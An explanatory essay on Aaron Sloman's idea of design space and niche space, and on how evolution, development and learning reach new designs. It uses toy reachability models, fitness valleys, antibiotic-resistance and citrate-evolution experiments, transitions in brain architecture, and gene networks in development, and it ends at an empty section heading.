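# How evolution, development, learning and training move minds through the space of possible designs

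## Designs, niches and the routes between them

In the study of minds, design space is the set of all possible designs for a system that takes in information and acts on it, together with the similarities and differences among those designs. It includes the designs of animals, people, robots and computer programs, as well as minds that have never existed. The corresponding niche space is the set of all possible sets of requirements that such a system might have to meet. Most research on minds describes single points in design space, such as how a bee finds its way home or how an adult remembers a face. Movement through design space is a separate subject. Species evolve, embryos grow, children learn, engineers rebuild machines, and AI companies train neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Each of these processes starts at one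 design and leads to others, and the designs it reaches depend heavily on how it moves through the space.

The framework comes from Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher who worked in the School of Computer Science at the University of Birmingham. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) rejected the idea that a creature or machine simply has a mind or lacks one. He proposed to stop looking for one dividing line and to explore the variety of mental skills and the software-like designs that produce them. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote, and he wanted findings from animal cognition and AI research to be discussed together, as Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*.

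The phrase caught on. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) included the minds that have arisen on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, forms that could have evolved but never did, and everything that AI researchers might build. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) equated all minds with software and concluded that there are infinitely many. Counting minds doesn't show which of them lie close together in the space, or which ones a frog, a child or a program could turn into. Sloman worked on those questions through the 1990s. In *The "Semantics" of Evolution*, Sloman (1998) tried to give one overview of the work of software engineers, AI designers and people who breed programs by simulated evolution, and noted how far it overlapped with theoretical biology and developmental psychology. On that view, an engineer rewriting a program and a species changing over a million years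 are the same kind of event, and we can ask the same questions about both.

### Designs

A design is the organisation of a system: its parts, what each part does, and how the parts interact. The large-scale division into parts and functions is usually called its architecture. Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, uses the word as people do for a building or a large organisation, whereas computer scientists often apply it to the lowest-level machinery. An animal's functions include external tasks, such as finding food and avoiding predators, and a longer list of internal ones, such as generating motives, choosing among them, making plans, spotting inconsistencies and checking a plan's progress.

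The same design can exist in different materials. To support this, Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, used the software engineer's idea of a virtual machine, which consists of software, such as a chess program or a word processor, and can run on very different hardware. Many different designs can also produce similar capabilities. So neither an animal's physical structure nor its visible behaviour is enough to determine its design, and Sloman admitted that there are no guaranteed tests. For most animals, nobody knows precisely which point in the space of designs they occupy.

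Designs also change during a life. Some researchers define an architecture as the part of a mind that stays fixed while its knowledge changes. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, objected that this definition rules out architectural development before anyone has looked for it. He thought humans add whole layers of control over many years. If he is right, a child who becomes able to monitor her own reasoning has moved to a different design, not just added knowledge to the old one.

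Sloman's own sketch of the human design has three layers. In the reactive layer, a response fires as soon as its triggering conditions are met, unless another reaction blocks it. The deliberative layer can represent several possible actions, compare them and choose one before acting. The third layer, which he called meta-management, monitors, evaluates and to some extent redirects the processes in the other two. Sloman conjectured that insects might have only the first layer and that rats might lack the third. He expected later work to show that the sketch was far too simple. Nothing below depends on its details, but it provides a clear example of two designs that differ in kind.

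### Niches, and why fit is not one score

A niche is a set of requirements and constraints for assessing a design. The term covers more than habitat. The niche of a frog in a pond includes catching insects, evading herons and finding a mate on a limited supply of energy. Parts of an organism have niches too, because a change in one part alters what the others must do. A customer's specification is a niche for a machine, and so is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Sloman pointed out that this test covers a tiny region of niche space, since a machine might pass it easily and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely.

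Several designs can serve one niche, and one design can face many niches, so there is no single right architecture. In the 1996 talk, Sloman held that comparing designs against a niche will generally give an analysis of trade-offs along several dimensions rather than a yes or a no. In the 2008 paper, he added that the assessment need not be a number or a "total" ordering, meaning a ranking that puts any two designs in order of merit. He preferred structured descriptions of strengths and weaknesses under various conditions and for various functions, which he compared to the more useful sort of consumer report.

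Combining a design's scores on several requirements into a single score loses information. Suppose a niche has two requirements, and design A scores 9 on the first and 2 on the second, while design B scores 4 and 7. Each design is better on one requirement, so to rank them by a single score, someone has to choose a weight w for the first requirement and 1 − w for the second. A's total is then 7w + 2 and B's is 7 − 3w. A wins if w is more than one half, B wins if it is less, and they tie at 5.5 if it is exactly one half, so the ranking depends on the weights. The original pairs of scores are more informative than the totals because they also show how the designs would rank under other weights.

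Newborn animals are a less artificial example. Some mammals can walk, find their mother's nipple and run with the herd shortly after birth, while a human infant can do almost none of this. The infant has the worse design if judged only by what it can do at that age. Sloman used this contrast to distinguish a system's power at a given moment from its potential to gain power through learning and self-modification. A consumer report on the two newborns would need separate entries for current power and potential. Potential is an unusual kind of strength because it concerns the other designs to which a design can lead.

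Evolutionary biologists, however, do reduce fit to a number, the expected count of surviving offspring. Sloman (2000), in *Interacting Trajectories in Design Space and Niche Space*, argued that whether a change brings higher fitness does not in general have a unique answer, because the new variant is better in some respects and worse in others, and each species' changes alter the niches of the rest. Both positions seem tenable for different purposes. An offspring count can predict which variant will spread in one population, in one environment, over a stated number of generations. It does not explain which strengths made the variant spread, and the ranking of variants may reverse when the environment shifts. Sloman's point is therefore strong where the aim is to understand a design or compare designs across niches, and much weaker as an objection to population genetics.

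Sloman made two further points that complicate any judgement that something is "well designed". First, the same behaviour can be subject to two sets of requirements, since for genes to persist, animals may sometimes have to act in ways that are not rational from their own point of view. Second, some features meet no requirement. Any complex working system has side effects, a few of them harmful, of mechanisms that spread because they did something else, and an observer who assumes that every feature of a mind is there for a reason will misread these side effects.

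### Trajectories and the routes that produce them

A trajectory is a sequence of changes from one design or niche to another. A route is a kind of process that produces trajectories. In the 1996 talk, Sloman sorted trajectories by where they can happen.

Some trajectories happen within an individual. Frogspawn becomes a tadpole and then an adult frog. A helpless human infant becomes a naughty child and later, in his example, a sophisticated quantum physicist. Other trajectories cannot happen within one individual and need gradual evolution across generations. For artefacts, the corresponding process is major re-engineering by somebody outside the system. He also included the evolution of a culture's shared concepts, skills and norms, because some learning takes longer than a lifetime or depends on dealings between people.

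Sloman's best-known illustration of a limit is his suspicion that no manipulation of the environment could turn a frog's egg into a giraffe. An experimenter who changes the water's temperature or chemistry, the food or the light will get larger, smaller, deformed or dead frogs. A giraffe is a possible design, and growth can produce one, since every giraffe grew from an egg cell. The obstacle is the combination of growth as the route and a frog's egg as the starting point. Sloman gave no proof, but hardly anyone would dispute the claim.

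Sloman was more careful about evolution. He left open whether selection over many generations could turn frogs into giraffes, and suggested that any such path might have to go back through a simpler form, such as a common ancestor. Frogs and giraffes do have a common ancestor, so an unbroken chain of living, breeding animals connects the two designs. But a lineage might not be able to follow the whole chain, because it would first have to evolve backwards from frog to ancestor, and the conditions that favoured each forward change may never favour its reversal.

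Later authors divide the processes slightly differently. *The Roots of Rationality*, a paper on why agents come to behave adaptively, lists six: thinking, learning and development in the individual, and market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution in populations. The list leaves out changes made by an engineer. Dickins and Levy (2001), in *Evolution, development and learning*, treat their three processes as similar in general character but different in time-scale and in the resources available to each. These differences are a good reason to split Sloman's first group, the changes within an individual, into development and learning. A tadpole growing legs and a physicist mastering algebra both change within one lifetime, but the two changes draw on different resources.

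The routes are not always easy to tell apart. Sloman noted that intelligent organisms interfere with evolution when they choose mates or breed other animals, and a dog breeder seems to be partly an engineer and partly a feature of the dogs' niche. A program that rewrites itself would be hard to classify as either learning or engineering, and in 1996 he considered how far such a program could go an open question. It is safer to identify a route by what it can change at each step, and under what conditions, than by its name.

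### Changes of degree and discontinuities

Some trajectories stay within a smooth region, as when an animal's nervous system gets faster or its memory gets larger, and every intermediate value makes sense. Others cross a discontinuity, a difference that no series of small changes in degree adds up to. Sloman gave three examples. One is the arrival of a notation or mechanism that can, in principle, build structures nested to any depth. Another is the step from propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words like "and" and "not", to predicate logic, which can also express "every" and "some". The third is the step from a purely reactive design to one that can deliberate. A reactive animal whose reactions became a thousand times faster would still not compare two possible actions before it moved.

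The section "Biology abhors a continuum" in Sloman's 2002 paper explains why he expected discontinuities everywhere. Genes cannot vary continuously, because DNA is made of separate units. Any stretch of time contains a finite number of generations, and so a finite number of evolutionary steps. Structure also comes in whole pieces. A working program, for example, cannot contain half of a conditional instruction. Sloman described similar steps in an individual's development. A new module forms, a link appears between two old ones, control of some task passes from one module to another, or a stored plan gains one extra test.

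The argument from genes and generations proves less than it may seem to. Evolution moves in discrete steps, but they can be so small and numerous that the change is continuous for most purposes, so they do not show that any important ability arrived in a single step. The argument from structure is better, because a plan either contains a given test or does not, though adding one test is also a small change. Sloman rejected both the belief in one great gulf between things with minds and things without, and the belief in a smooth gradation with no divisions. He proposed instead that there are many small discontinuities, with different species, and the same person at different ages, on different sides of different ones. He therefore thought it pointless to ask exactly when a child begins to "understand", since the word covers a loose cluster of abilities that arrive separately.

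A route through the space of designs can therefore cross a discontinuity. Sloman thought evolution had crossed the one between reacting and deliberating, since he took the reactive mechanisms in the human brain to be the oldest and the deliberative ones to have come later. A person who learns a new algebraic formula crosses a tiny one. For any particular discontinuity, it is useful to ask which routes cross it, either in one step or through a series of tolerable steps. To answer this, Sloman recommended finding the major discontinuities and comparing the designs and the requirements before and after each. He doubted that merely simulating evolution would do as well, because a simulation can produce an impressive creature without its makers learning why that design worked or what the alternatives were.

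### What makes a design reachable

The word "possible" is ambiguous when applied to a design, as the example of the frog's egg showed. A more exact idea is a route's reachable region, which is the set of designs the route can lead to from a given start, within given time and resources, with more than negligible probability. Defining such a region requires specifying five things.

1. The starting design.
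2. The steps that the process allows, meaning which changes it can make in one move.
3. What must hold of every intermediate. In evolution each one must be viable, that is, able to survive and reproduce in its current niche. A machine on a workbench may lie in pieces for a month.
4. The time and resources available, such as generations, years, food, money or computing power.
5. The probability of success below which one stops counting a design as reachable.

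In symbols, with s for the start, M for the permitted steps, V for the set of acceptable intermediates, T for the time and resources, and p for the threshold:

```
R = { d : Prob( the process arrives at d | s, M, V, T ) > p }
```

As a toy example, suppose that designs are strings of three digits, each 0 or 1, which gives eight possible designs, and that five of them are viable in the current niche: 000, 100, 110, 101 and 011. A line connects any two viable designs that differ in exactly one digit.

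```
            110
             |
    000 --- 100 --- 101            011
```

An evolving lineage starts at design 000. It can change one digit per generation, and every design on the way must be viable. Of the three designs it can reach first, 100 is viable, while 010 and 001 are fatal. From 100 the lineage can go on to 110 or 101, but the only viable neighbour of either is 100. The lineage can therefore reach only four of the five viable designs. It can't reach the fifth, 011, because all three of that design's neighbours (111, 001 and 010) are fatal.

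A learner that starts at 100 and can change only the last digit reaches two designs, 100 and 101. An engineer who can change several digits at once, and who does not need the half-finished product to work, can go straight from 000 to 011 and reach all five designs.

| Process | Start | Steps allowed | Intermediates | Viable designs reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving lineage | 000 | one digit at a time | all must be viable | 000, 100, 110, 101 |
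| Learner | 100 | last digit only | all must be viable | 100, 101 |
| Engineer | 000 | any number of digits | no condition | all five |

The reachable region changes if any one of the conditions changes. A lineage that starts at 011 can never leave it. One that starts at 000 and has time for only one change reaches two designs instead of four. The learner reaches two designs only because of where it starts. At 000, 110 or 011, its one permitted change would be fatal, so it would reach nothing new. If intermediates did not have to be viable, as might be the case in a sheltered process, even single-digit changes could reach 011, through 010 or 001.

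The niche also determines which strings are viable. Suppose conditions change for a while and 111 can survive. A lineage at 110 can then move to 111 and on to 011. If the old conditions return, 111 dies out but the lineage at 011 survives, with a design that a biologist who knew only the present niche would have called unreachable. The example also illustrates, on a small scale, Sloman's guess about frogs and giraffes. To get from 110 to 101, a lineage must first lose a digit it had gained and return to 100, the form that both came from.

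### Possible in principle and likely in practice

If the threshold p is zero and time is unlimited, the reachable region contains every design that is possible in principle. A limited budget and a threshold above zero restrict the region to designs that are likely to be reached in practice, so it can be far smaller.

The word "never" in the three-digit example depended on the rule that only one digit changes at a time. Suppose instead that each digit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in each offspring. A parent at 110 then produces an offspring at 011 about once in a million births, when the first and last digits flip and the middle one stays the same. In a thousand births from such parents, the chance of seeing 011 at least once is about one in a thousand, which most people would call out of reach. In ten million births, the chance is above 99.99 per cent. The two cases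 differ only in the number of births, since the design, the niche and the mechanism of change are the same.

Allowing larger steps has a drawback that is easy to miss in the toy example, where the engineer could have found 011 by trying all eight strings. With a hundred digits instead of three, each random rewrite of the whole string has about one chance in 10^30 of hitting a particular target. Adding permitted steps never reduces the set of designs that are possible in principle, but it can reduce the set that is likely in practice, because the process spreads its attempts over more candidates. The engineer's wide reach therefore depends on having both permission to make large changes and some reason to expect that a particular change will work.

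Sloman drew the same distinction when discussing how to make a human-like mind. He thought that the intricate three-dimensional structure of a fully functional adult brain might make it physically impossible to assemble one directly, but that it might be possible to grow one in a laboratory through development and learning. He was undecided about a software equivalent, which might be possible in theory but not in practice if it had to run on physical machinery within human-like limits of weight, size, speed and energy use. Writing in 1996, he expected opinions to differ until more research was done. The example of the brain suggests that engineers may not be able to build every design that growth and learning can produce. Growth and learning produce adult brains in every generation, whereas an engineer would have to put the parts in place with whatever tools exist.

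## Evolution across generations

Suppose a frog's egg carries a copying error in a gene that affects the nerve cells between eye and tongue. The frog that grows from the egg strikes at slightly smaller flies than its relatives. If small flies are common, it eats more and has more offspring, about half of which inherit the error. Over many generations the new version of the gene may replace the old one, and the typical frog then has a slightly different design. One step of evolution has four stages: a heritable variant appears, an animal develops with it, animals with and without it leave different numbers of offspring, and the variant spreads through the population or disappears.

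Short summaries of evolution often leave out development, the process that generates an organism from its genetic description. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, counted it among three processes that every evolving system needs, whether in nature or in a computer. The other two are evaluating the organism and reproducing the successful ones with variation. Development determines how far a mutation moves the design. A small change in the genes can produce a large change in the animal, so a lineage can make large jumps in design even when its genes change one at a time. Real organisms occupy only patches of the space of possible forms, and Ramsey and Fábregas-Tejeda give two reasons for this in *The Matrix Account of Niche Construction*. Some variants arise and do badly, and others never arise because embryos don't grow that way.

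Even a useful mutation usually disappears, since a frog that carries one can still be eaten before it breeds. In the standard model of population genetics, a single new copy that raises the expected number of offspring by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of taking over a large population. With a 1 per cent advantage, about 49 out of 50 such mutations disappear. One that survives its risky early generations takes over a population of size N in roughly (2/s) ln N generations. For a 1 per cent advantage among a million animals, that is about 2,800 generations.

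### Why the intermediates matter more than the size of the space

A vast number of possible designs does not by itself make good ones hard for evolution to find. A small protein with 100 positions and 20 possible amino acids at each has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. But any two of these sequences differ at no more than 100 positions, and each has only 1,900 neighbours one substitution away (100 positions times 19 alternatives). If every correct substitution brought some benefit, a lineage could get from any sequence to any other by trying at most 190,000 variants, which is not many for bacteria.

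The search is much harder if a substitution is useless by itself. There are 1,900 possible single changes, but about 1.8 million pairs if two must arrive together and about 1.1 billion triples if three must. A long path of useful steps is therefore much easier to follow than a short path that requires two or more changes at once.

The biologist John Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural Selection and the Concept of a Protein Space*, compared protein evolution to a word game. The player changes one letter at a time, and each result must be an English word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Most four-letter strings are nonsense, but the player can still get from one word to another if a chain of real words connects them. Each step in evolution must likewise produce an animal that can survive and breed, because one that dies before breeding leaves no descendants in which the next mutation could occur.

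In a large population, a variant that lives and breeds but leaves slightly fewer offspring than its rivals will usually die out. Selection alone therefore carries a population along a path only when every step is an improvement, which is a much stricter condition than every step being viable.

Weinreich, Delaney, DePristo and colleagues (2006) tested how tightly selection limits the order in which mutations can accumulate in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*. They studied β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations in its gene together raise resistance to one of these drugs, cefotaxime, about 100,000-fold. The team built all 32 combinations of the five, put them into the bacterium *E. coli* and measured the resistance of each. The five mutations can arise in 120 orders. In 102 of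 these, at least one step failed to raise resistance, because four of the five mutations increased it only in some combinations. That left 18 orders open to selection, many of them very improbable.

The experiment ruled out 85 per cent of the direct orders in which the five mutations could accumulate. This strongly limited the paths evolution could take, but in this case the mutant with all five mutations remained reachable. The experiment used resistance to one drug as a substitute for fitness and did not consider detours through other mutations.

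*Designing Antibiotic Cycling Strategies by Determining and Understanding Local Adaptive Landscapes* reports later tests on the same family of enzymes. They covered every combination of the four mutations in each of two natural variants, against 15 antibiotics. Again, mutations that helped in some genetic backgrounds did not help in all. A mutation's effect can also depend on the starting enzyme. In *Known Evolutionary Paths Are Accessible to Engineered ß-Lactamases Having Altered Protein Motions*, researchers put two of the five mutations from the 2006 experiment into three versions of the enzyme. The pair improved the enzyme's efficiency in all three, but each mutation alone had significantly different effects on the bacteria's resistance across the versions.

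### Fitness valleys

Two designs can both work well while the designs between them work badly. Biologists call the gap a fitness valley because they picture designs as points on a landscape whose height is fitness. TEM-1 and CTX-M-15, two working β-lactamases, seem to lie on opposite sides of one. They have different amino acids at position 251, and *Local and Global Protein Interactions Contribute to Residue Entrenchment in Beta-Lactamase TEM-1* reports that swapping them severely damaged both enzymes. In the small group of enzymes with the rarer amino acid, three other positions seem to have evolved together with it. The swap might have been harmless in a lineage where those three positions had changed first.

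Luck can carry a small population across a shallow valley. Some individuals leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to their design, and the resulting changes in how common variants are from one generation to the next are called genetic drift. By the geneticist Motoo Kimura's standard formula, a mutation that reduces offspring by 0.1 per cent has a 0.9 per cent chance of taking over a population of 100 bacteria. A mutation with no effect has a 1 per cent chance, so selection makes little difference. Among 10,000 bacteria, the harmful mutation's chance falls to about four in a trillion. However, small populations produce fewer mutations, and harmful mutations that don't lead to a better design spread in them just as easily as those that do.

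A large population can cross by double mutation. The first mutation doesn't have to take over. It only has to persist in a few individuals until one of their descendants gains the second. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) analysed this process in *Stochastic Tunnels in Evolutionary Dynamics*. If the intermediate is exactly as fit as its parents, the expected wait in generations is about

```
T ≈ 1 / ( N · u1 · √(u2 · P) )
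```

where N is the population size, u1 and u2 are the chances of the first and second mutation per birth, and P is the chance that one individual with both mutations founds a line that takes over.

The square root comes from how neutral families grow and die. The descendants of one neutral mutant have only about a 1/k chance of lasting k generations. If they do, about k of them are alive at that point, and the family has had roughly k² births in all. A family needs about 1/(u2·P) births to produce a successful double mutant, so it has to last about 1/√(u2·P) generations, and its chance of doing so is about √(u2·P).

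In a population of a million, with mutation rates of one in a hundred million and P = 0.01 (an advantage of about half a per cent), the wait is ten million generations if the intermediate is neutral. If the intermediate reduces fitness by 1 per cent, the wait is about ten billion generations. If both mutations had to occur in the same birth, it would be a trillion. The formula applies only when the population is well above 1/√(u2·P), here 100,000, because in smaller populations the neutral intermediate is more likely to take over before the second mutation occurs.

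A lineage may also be able to go around a fitness valley. Many mutations make no difference to how well a design works, so large sets of equally fit variants can be connected by single changes. A population drifts through such a network without losing fitness, and a mutation that would be fatal in one part of the network may be useful in another. β-lactamases of the TEM family look well suited to this. *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance* reports that more than 200 of their positions can change, and that a third of positions tolerate more than five different amino acids. Yet only 82 positions varied among the 204 TEM mutants then known, and 85 per cent of the substitutions were at 17 positions. So even when a network is large, real lineages may not have moved far through it. Laboratory tests of single positions also provide little evidence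 about which combinations of changes an enzyme would tolerate.

### Reuse, and the bacteria that learned to eat citrate

A part that spread because it did one job can sometimes do another. Because the part already exists, the lineage doesn't have to survive with a half-built version of it. A well-studied case comes from a long-term experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Each day, researchers move a sample of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take in when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population had evolved the ability to take in citrate in the presence of oxygen.

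Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, tested whether the evolution of citrate use had required one extremely rare mutation or an ordinary mutation that only worked after others. The laboratory had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so the researchers could restart the population from different points in its past. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones evolved the ability again significantly more often. The researchers concluded that some earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

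Blount and colleagues (2012) later studied the genomes and found how the change worked. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. In this population, a stretch of DNA containing the gene had been duplicated. The second copy of the gene ended up beside a switch that is active when oxygen is present, so the bacteria gained a new use for a protein they already had.

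It is less clear how much the earlier mutations mattered. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. The long wait in Lenski's experiment was therefore due to its conditions as well as the distance between the designs. Citrate use was always in the reachable region in principle, but the bacteria's history and how the researchers fed them changed how likely it was.

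### Rewarding the simpler functions

*The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami, 2003) reports experiments on small computer programs that copied themselves with errors and competed for processing time. Lenski and his colleagues could record every mutation and remove the benefit of one intermediate function while leaving the rest alone, which nobody can do in bacteria. A program earned extra time by performing any of nine logical operations on binary numbers, none of which the ancestral program could perform. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers and marks the places where their digits agree. The shortest known program for it took 19 instructions.

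EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the eight simpler operations also earned a reward, and in none of 50 when only EQU did. The populations rewarded only for EQU still tried more different programs on average. No single simpler operation was essential, since EQU still evolved when the team withdrew the reward for any one of them.

The records also show lineages passing through fitness valleys. On the path of 111 mutational steps from the ancestor to EQU in one population, 45 steps raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU was very harmful when it occurred, and EQU depended on it. The experiment is good evidence that a sequence of useful intermediates can lead to a function that would otherwise be out of reach. It can't show how often such sequences occur in nature, because the experimenters chose the rewards and made them larger for harder operations.

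### When the map moves

In most of these cases, the experimenters kept the niche fixed. Sloman argued in *Interacting Trajectories in Design Space and Niche Space* that in nature, when one species' design changes, the niches of other species change too, and their responses alter the first species' niche. If herons evolve sharper sight, a frog that was safe in shallow water may no longer survive there. Frogs that notice a shadow sooner then have an advantage, and if they become more common, herons will find frogs harder to catch.

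A change in one species can greatly affect which designs another can reach. Suppose that better shadow detection takes two mutations in a population of a million frogs, with the same mutation rates as before, and that the first brings a 1 per cent disadvantage because it adds nerve cells that have no benefit yet. The expected wait is about ten billion generations. Now suppose that the herons have sharper eyes, so even a slight improvement in shadow detection helps and the first mutation brings a 1 per cent advantage instead. A copy that will spread arises after about 5,000 generations and takes about 2,800 more to spread through the population. A successful second mutation follows after about another 10,000, so the whole change takes fewer than 20,000 generations. A different change in the herons could just as easily have made the improvement practically unreachable.

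Animals also alter their own niches. Ramsey and Fábregas-Tejeda distinguish changes to the animal itself (an octopus changes colour), to its surroundings (sloths may fertilise the trees they feed on) and to the relation between the two (a mountain goat grazes lower down in winter). The citrate-using bacteria altered their niche too, by opening up a new food supply. Bacteria that still lived on glucose survived alongside them for thousands of generations, in a flask where the mix of competitors and food had changed.

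The most important change of this kind for brains may have come more than 500 million years ago. *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* (Coombs and Trestman, 2025) cites fossil evidence that arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, were the first animals with complex eyes. Many researchers suspect that an arms race between predators and prey followed. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) links more integrated nervous systems to food webs in which animals had to respond ever faster. Both accounts are plausible, but fossils preserve eyes far better than the neural circuits behind them.

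### Transitions in the evolution of minds

A new design can also make further designs reachable. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, argue that this happened at least five times in animal nervous systems. They define a transition as a change in the brain's computational architecture, meaning the basic operations, representations, memory and control flow available to it. A new ability, such as language or planning, doesn't count as a transition. Control flow is the route information takes from the senses to action, and how the parts of the system coordinate along the way. Populations on either side of a transition may have much the same abilities at first and differ mainly in what their descendants can evolve.

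| Architecture | Example | Control flow | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | hydra | local links between sensors and muscles in a diffuse net | getting used to a stimulus, simple associations |
| Centralised | flatworm | mainly forward, from the senses through a brain to the body | learning that combines several senses or depends on context |
| Recurrent | insects | loops in which later stages influence earlier ones | working memory, links between events separated in time |
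| Laminated | vertebrates, cephalopods | several looping subsystems in parallel | prediction over several time-scales, one representation with several uses |
| Reflective | humans | the system represents and alters its own control flow | new mental procedures, efficient use of symbolic language |

The evidence comes mostly from the anatomy and learning of living animals. Hydra has three separate networks of nerve cells, each controlling a different movement, which suggests how a simple net can divide into specialised parts. Maps of the nematode worm's brain show signals flowing mainly forward, while similar maps of the fruit fly's brain show loops between its major systems. Layered brains occur in both vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus.

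Any such account has to explain why the first animals with a new architecture did better, since benefits to their distant descendants could not have helped it spread. Barron and colleagues suggest that each architecture did an existing task with less energy. Brains use a lot of energy. The human brain is 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of its daily energy. Twenty organs that each connect to every other need 190 links, but they need only 20 if each connects to one centre. A recurrent network can send information through the same cells several times, whereas a feed-forward network needs extra layers to do the same work. On this view, new architectures spread because they saved energy, and the wider range of designs they made reachable was a side effect.

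Barron and colleagues present this as an account of how the transitions could have happened. They also mention drawbacks: a centralised system is more vulnerable to catastrophic damage, and a recurrent one is harder to train. They argue that a lineage is unlikely to revert once it has evolved functions that the older architecture cannot easily copy. Their case is strongest for the first three transitions, where they compare the drawbacks of the new architecture with those of the old. For lamination and reflection, they mostly list advantages.

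Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, is sympathetic to the account but thinks it says too little about development, ecology and how animals change their own niches. What counts as efficient depends on how an animal lives, so saving energy can't explain a transition without reference to the animal's niche. Saberi also compares the account with that of Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, in which new kinds of learning came first and nervous systems then changed to support them. He considers the two accounts complementary, but they disagree about what spread first, which may be hard to settle because brains rarely fossilise.

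Another critic, Nejad Kourki, adds an earlier "transition zero", in which an animal's cells coordinated their movements before any had specialised as nerve cells. He finds that the last three transitions correspond only loosely to the growth in structural complexity he studies. He also lists flatworms among animals whose nervous systems lack considerable integration, although Barron and colleagues use a flatworm as their example of centralisation.

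Coombs and Trestman put arthropods in the same class of complex brains and cognition as vertebrates and cephalopods, whereas Barron and colleagues place insects one transition earlier. Coombs and Trestman count high-resolution eyes, flexible limbs and fast movement among the traits that mattered most, along with layered visual structures in the brain. Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object more generally to separating cognition from the control of a particular body. They note that visual connections extend through much of the primate cortex, so nobody can say where seeing stops and thinking begins. If they are right, a list of architectures that omits eyes and limbs leaves out part of what evolved. Even so, Barron and colleagues could accept that the body determines which architectures are advantageous and still be right that the architecture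 limits what can evolve next.

Large cognitive differences might also evolve without any change of architecture. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, propose that selection mostly adjusts how animals learn, including how quickly memories strengthen and fade. In their example, each sighting of an object adds 1 unit to a memory, the memory loses 0.1 units a minute, and it becomes permanent at 4 units. An animal that sees the object every five minutes forms a permanent memory within 30 to 40 minutes, but one that sees it once an hour never does. If the rate of loss doubled to 0.2, the first animal would never form the memory either, because it would lose each gain before the next sighting. A small change in the rate of forgetting can thus determine whether an animal learns something at all. Lotem and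 Halpern extend the idea to sequence learning, where they think different settings of a similar process could explain the apparent gap between humans and other animals. Their simulations show that these abilities could have evolved gradually in this way, but don't establish that they did.

Reflection is the hardest transition to divide into small steps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats it, like the origin of the genetic code, as a case in which a code and its interpreter must emerge together. Instructions are useless to a brain that can't follow them, and the ability to follow instructions seems useless without any. This has the form of a fitness valley, and reuse is one possible way across. Barron and colleagues mention a proposal that Broca's area, a brain region with a large role in human language, was originally good at recognising patterns in long sequences, which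 would also have helped with making tools. They leave open whether reflection requires language or the reverse, and they do not describe a series of intermediate animals, each better off than the last, that would lead across the valley.

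## Development from egg to adult

Every generation has to build its design again from a single cell. An adult frog has almost the same DNA as the egg it grew from, but the egg can't see, swim or catch a fly. Development turns the egg into the adult by changing which genes are active, how many cells there are, where they lie and how they connect.

### How one genome produces many kinds of cell

A gene affects a cell only when the cell uses it to make something, usually a protein. Some proteins attach to DNA and switch other genes on or off, so the activity of each gene depends on others. A network of this sort can settle into several stable patterns of activity, and each pattern gives a different kind of cell. The simplest case has two genes, each making a protein that blocks the other gene. If x and y are the amounts of the two proteins, a common model is

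```
dx/dt = a / (1 + y²) − x
dy/dt = a / (1 + x²) − y
```

In each line, the first term is the rate at which the cell makes the protein, and the second is the rate at which the protein breaks down. When a is 1.5, every cell ends up with equal amounts of the two proteins, about 0.86 of each. When a is above 2, this balance is unstable. When a is 2.5, a cell ends up with x = 2 and y = 0.5, or the reverse, depending on which protein had a small lead. Two cells with identical DNA can therefore become different, and they stay different after the cause of the lead has gone.

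Signals from other cells often provide that lead. Cells along the lower edge of the embryonic spinal cord release a protein called Sonic hedgehog, which becomes more dilute with distance. Cells at one level of exposure become motor neurons, which control muscles, and cells further away become neurons that relay signals within the cord. Prescott and Krubitzer's *Evo-devo* describes an experiment in which researchers made one spot in a mouse's developing forebrain produce too much of a signalling protein. The extra signal caused the same building process to run twice, and the mouse grew a second complete map of its whiskers, a mirror image of the normal one.

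Growth multiplies the effects of small changes in timing. If the cells that give rise to the cortex double three more times before they start producing neurons, there are eight times as many of these cells. Prescott and Krubitzer also report that a single change to this early stage in mice produced a folded cortex like a primate's instead of the usual smooth one. Later stages partly compensated for the extra cells, but the mice had other brain abnormalities and could not survive.

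Neurons then have to connect. Growing axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, follow chemical signals to roughly the right region and make more connections than the adult will keep. Electrical activity helps determine which survive. Before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, so neighbouring cells fire at about the same time. Axons that fire together tend to keep connections to the same targets, which sharpens the brain's map of the retina.

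### Why the genome can't list the connections

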